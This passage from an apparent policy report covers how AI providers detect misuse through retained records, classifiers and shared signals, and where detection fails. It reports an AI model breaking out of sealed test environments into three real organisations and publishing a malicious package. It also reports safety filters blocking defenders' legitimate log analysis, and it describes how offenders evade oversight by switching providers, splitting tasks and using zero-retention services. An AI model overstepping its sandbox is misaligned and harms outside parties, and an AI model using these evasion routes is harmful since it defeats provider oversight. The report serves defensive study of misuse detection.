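accounts. With 1,000 accounts, 100 requests would expose about 95 of them and 1,000 requests about 632. The method fails if the reseller secretly answers with a different model, as a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group did to people who thought they were buying cheap access to Claude. A provider could also leave decoy API keys in public code. Since no customer owns a decoy, anyone who uses one has picked it up from somewhere they shouldn't have, and the provider gets a reliable label.

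A provider can search old records once it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, to find out whether Anthropic's own models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and within a day had found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude had published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

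That search was fast in large part because the question was narrow. Whether a run reached the internet has a fairly clear answer, but searching customer traffic for unknown kinds of misuse would produce false alarms, as any monitor does.

### Why a late discovery needs old records

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. If the company had deleted its test records after 30 days, as it generally does with business customers' conversations, the evidence would have been gone by then.

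How much a provider loses by deleting records depends on how long discovery takes. Let m be the median delay in days and R the number of days that the provider keeps records. If the chance of discovery stays the same from day to day, the share of cases discovered while the first records still exist is

1 − 2^(−R/m)

If the median delay were 60 days, a made-up figure, keeping records for 30 days would cover 29 per cent of cases, 90 days would cover 65 per cent and a year would cover over 98 per cent, so the first extra months help most. Recent records of a long operation may remain after the oldest have been deleted, but investigators often need the oldest ones to learn how the attacker got in.

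Under zero data retention, investigators have no stored conversations to search. According to Anthropic, the platform that gave life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' requests. Anthropic's investigation began when its biology classifier blocked help with a grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Classifiers like this one still work under zero retention. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service, which probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about the platform. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the scientists kept reaching its models through partners with zero retention.

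### What the providers keep

The table shows Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules in late 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets special rules for its most capable models, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards. Anthropic has separate rules for consumers. The 30-day default for OpenAI comes from Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and answers |
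|---|---|
| Claude for businesses, most models | 30 days as standard, or not at all for eligible customers |
| Claude for businesses, Fable and Mythos | At least 30 days, with a temporary exemption on Fable for some customers' internal use |
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. If the user allows training, up to 5 years with identifying details removed |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default, or not at all for approved customers |

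Google's published retention period for its Gemini API was 55 days in 2025. Each company makes exceptions. Anthropic can keep material longer for a safety investigation or a legal duty. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child abuse, even for zero-retention customers, because US law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic requires data retention for its strongest models, but *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that customers can switch on storage for one part of their account and leave it off for the rest. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules, which is reasonable for a bank but doesn't help if the customer is involved in the abuse.

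### The case against keeping more

Businesses have good reasons to object to longer storage. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, many of which accepted the security argument but said they couldn't easily use a model that stored their data. A company that lets another firm store its clients' information may have to notify every client and rewrite contracts. In some fields, rules also restrict who may read the material. An investigator at an AI company shouldn't be reading a lawyer's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports, even if the investigator handles them responsibly.

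The prompts also contain information about people who never agreed to its collection, such as patients and employees. European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Even a well-run store of conversations is attractive to thieves, and courts can demand access to it.

To limit the intrusion, Anthropic by default lets none of its staff read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. These protections are sensible, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow its own rules.

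The newer designs, which let a customer keep the records in its own cloud storage, answer much of this objection. They work well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know, but they can also help a dishonest customer. Anthropic's version sends its flags directly to the customer, so if the life scientists' platform had qualified for it, the flags would have warned the people who were evading Anthropic's rules. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI also receives the type and severity of the problem and can act on them. Either way, the provider has to be careful about which customers it admits. Anthropic offers its temporary exemption mainly for customers' internal applications, but it also lets some products built on Claude extend the option to their own business customers, whom Anthropic knows less directly.

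### Operations that use several companies

Even a company's complete records cover only the part of an operation that used its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders typically combine AI models with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some use different models at different stages of an operation.

In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found that a hashtag from the report had been used on X and two other sites, with cartoons that apparently came from other companies' models. Hardly anyone saw the cartoons, but the refusal hadn't prevented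 the campaign. If the user had gone elsewhere for the editing too, OpenAI might have recorded the case as a success.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu chose between providers more deliberately, switching from Fable to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. Before Zhipu released its GLM 5.3 model, its researchers turned public lists of software flaws into security puzzles so they could train on strong models' solutions. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, the researchers sent the puzzles to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

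Fable's safeguards therefore moved at least some of the work to a competitor. Splitting the work also made each half look more innocent, because one company received security puzzles, which students solve for fun, and the other received requests to mark somebody's answers.

### What companies can tell one another

Platforms have shared evidence of child abuse images for years. In 2009 Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a short code, or hash, that changes little when someone resizes or recolours the picture. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, and a platform can compare every upload with a list without holding the known images itself. A match means nearly the same thing on every platform, because the picture is illegal whoever sends it.

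Through Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, companies share usernames, email addresses and other signs of people who abuse children online. Each company investigates these signs under its own rules before it acts. During the pilot, Meta used web links from the file-hosting service Mega to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

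The closest equivalent among AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. The published misuse cases contain more about direct contact between companies than about sharing through the Forum. For example, Anthropic told other affected AI companies about the life scientists' platform, and OpenAI got its lead from Meta.

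Fixed technical details are the easiest to share. Anthropic published the domains, a server address and the app names behind the fake dating apps, but told only Apple and Google how the apps evaded app-store checks. A hash can identify a malware file as it does an image, but it stops matching once an agent rebuilds the file. Companies could also search for some prompts. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request when they collected Claude's reasoning, so another company could have searched for that text, though the operators could easily have reworded it.

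A pattern of behaviour is much harder to share. The same steps can be an attack or an authorised security test. A cluster of suspicious requests also depends partly on the model that turned them into numbers, and another company's model would turn the same requests into different numbers. To explain the pattern clearly, a provider may have to show examples, which can contain customers' secrets and victims' passwords. Explaining the pattern also reveals how the provider detects abuse, and each recipient makes a leak more likely. Under the new privacy designs, a provider may have little to explain, since a message that an unnamed customer has a serious cybersecurity problem gives another company nothing to search for.

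Competition law allows some sharing of technical information. American authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to violate competition law. A 2015 law added an explicit exemption, although Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in 2025. Rivals take a bigger risk if they discuss prices or agree on which customers to refuse, so it is safer for each company to decide for itself, as Lantern's members do. Illicit distillation is particularly awkward, because the companies sharing the evidence compete with the company they want to keep out.

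Whether privacy law allows sharing also depends on what is shared and why. European law recognises fraud prevention as a possible reason to process personal data, but the sharing must be necessary and must not override the interests of the person concerned. Sending another provider the address of a server used in an attack is easier to justify than sending it a suspect's conversations. Companies also need a way to correct mistakes, or one provider's false positive could lock an honest customer out of all of them.

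### Models that no provider can watch

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. No provider sees the requests, so no provider can ban the user's account or search stored records. The documents of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement mention DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI learned of this only because the user also used a ChatGPT account for office work.

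Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can add to the problem. Anthropic's own research found that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous biological or cybersecurity skills even when those answers contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. If the new model's developer releases it for download, a provider can no longer see misuse that it might once have noticed. A drop in the cases a provider detects may therefore mean only that offenders have switched to models it can't monitor.

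Detection then depends on those who encounter the operation later. Social networks can still find the fake accounts, and a company can still notice an intruder in its network. These defenders may need open-weight models too. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked them because the logs were full of attack commands. They finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.
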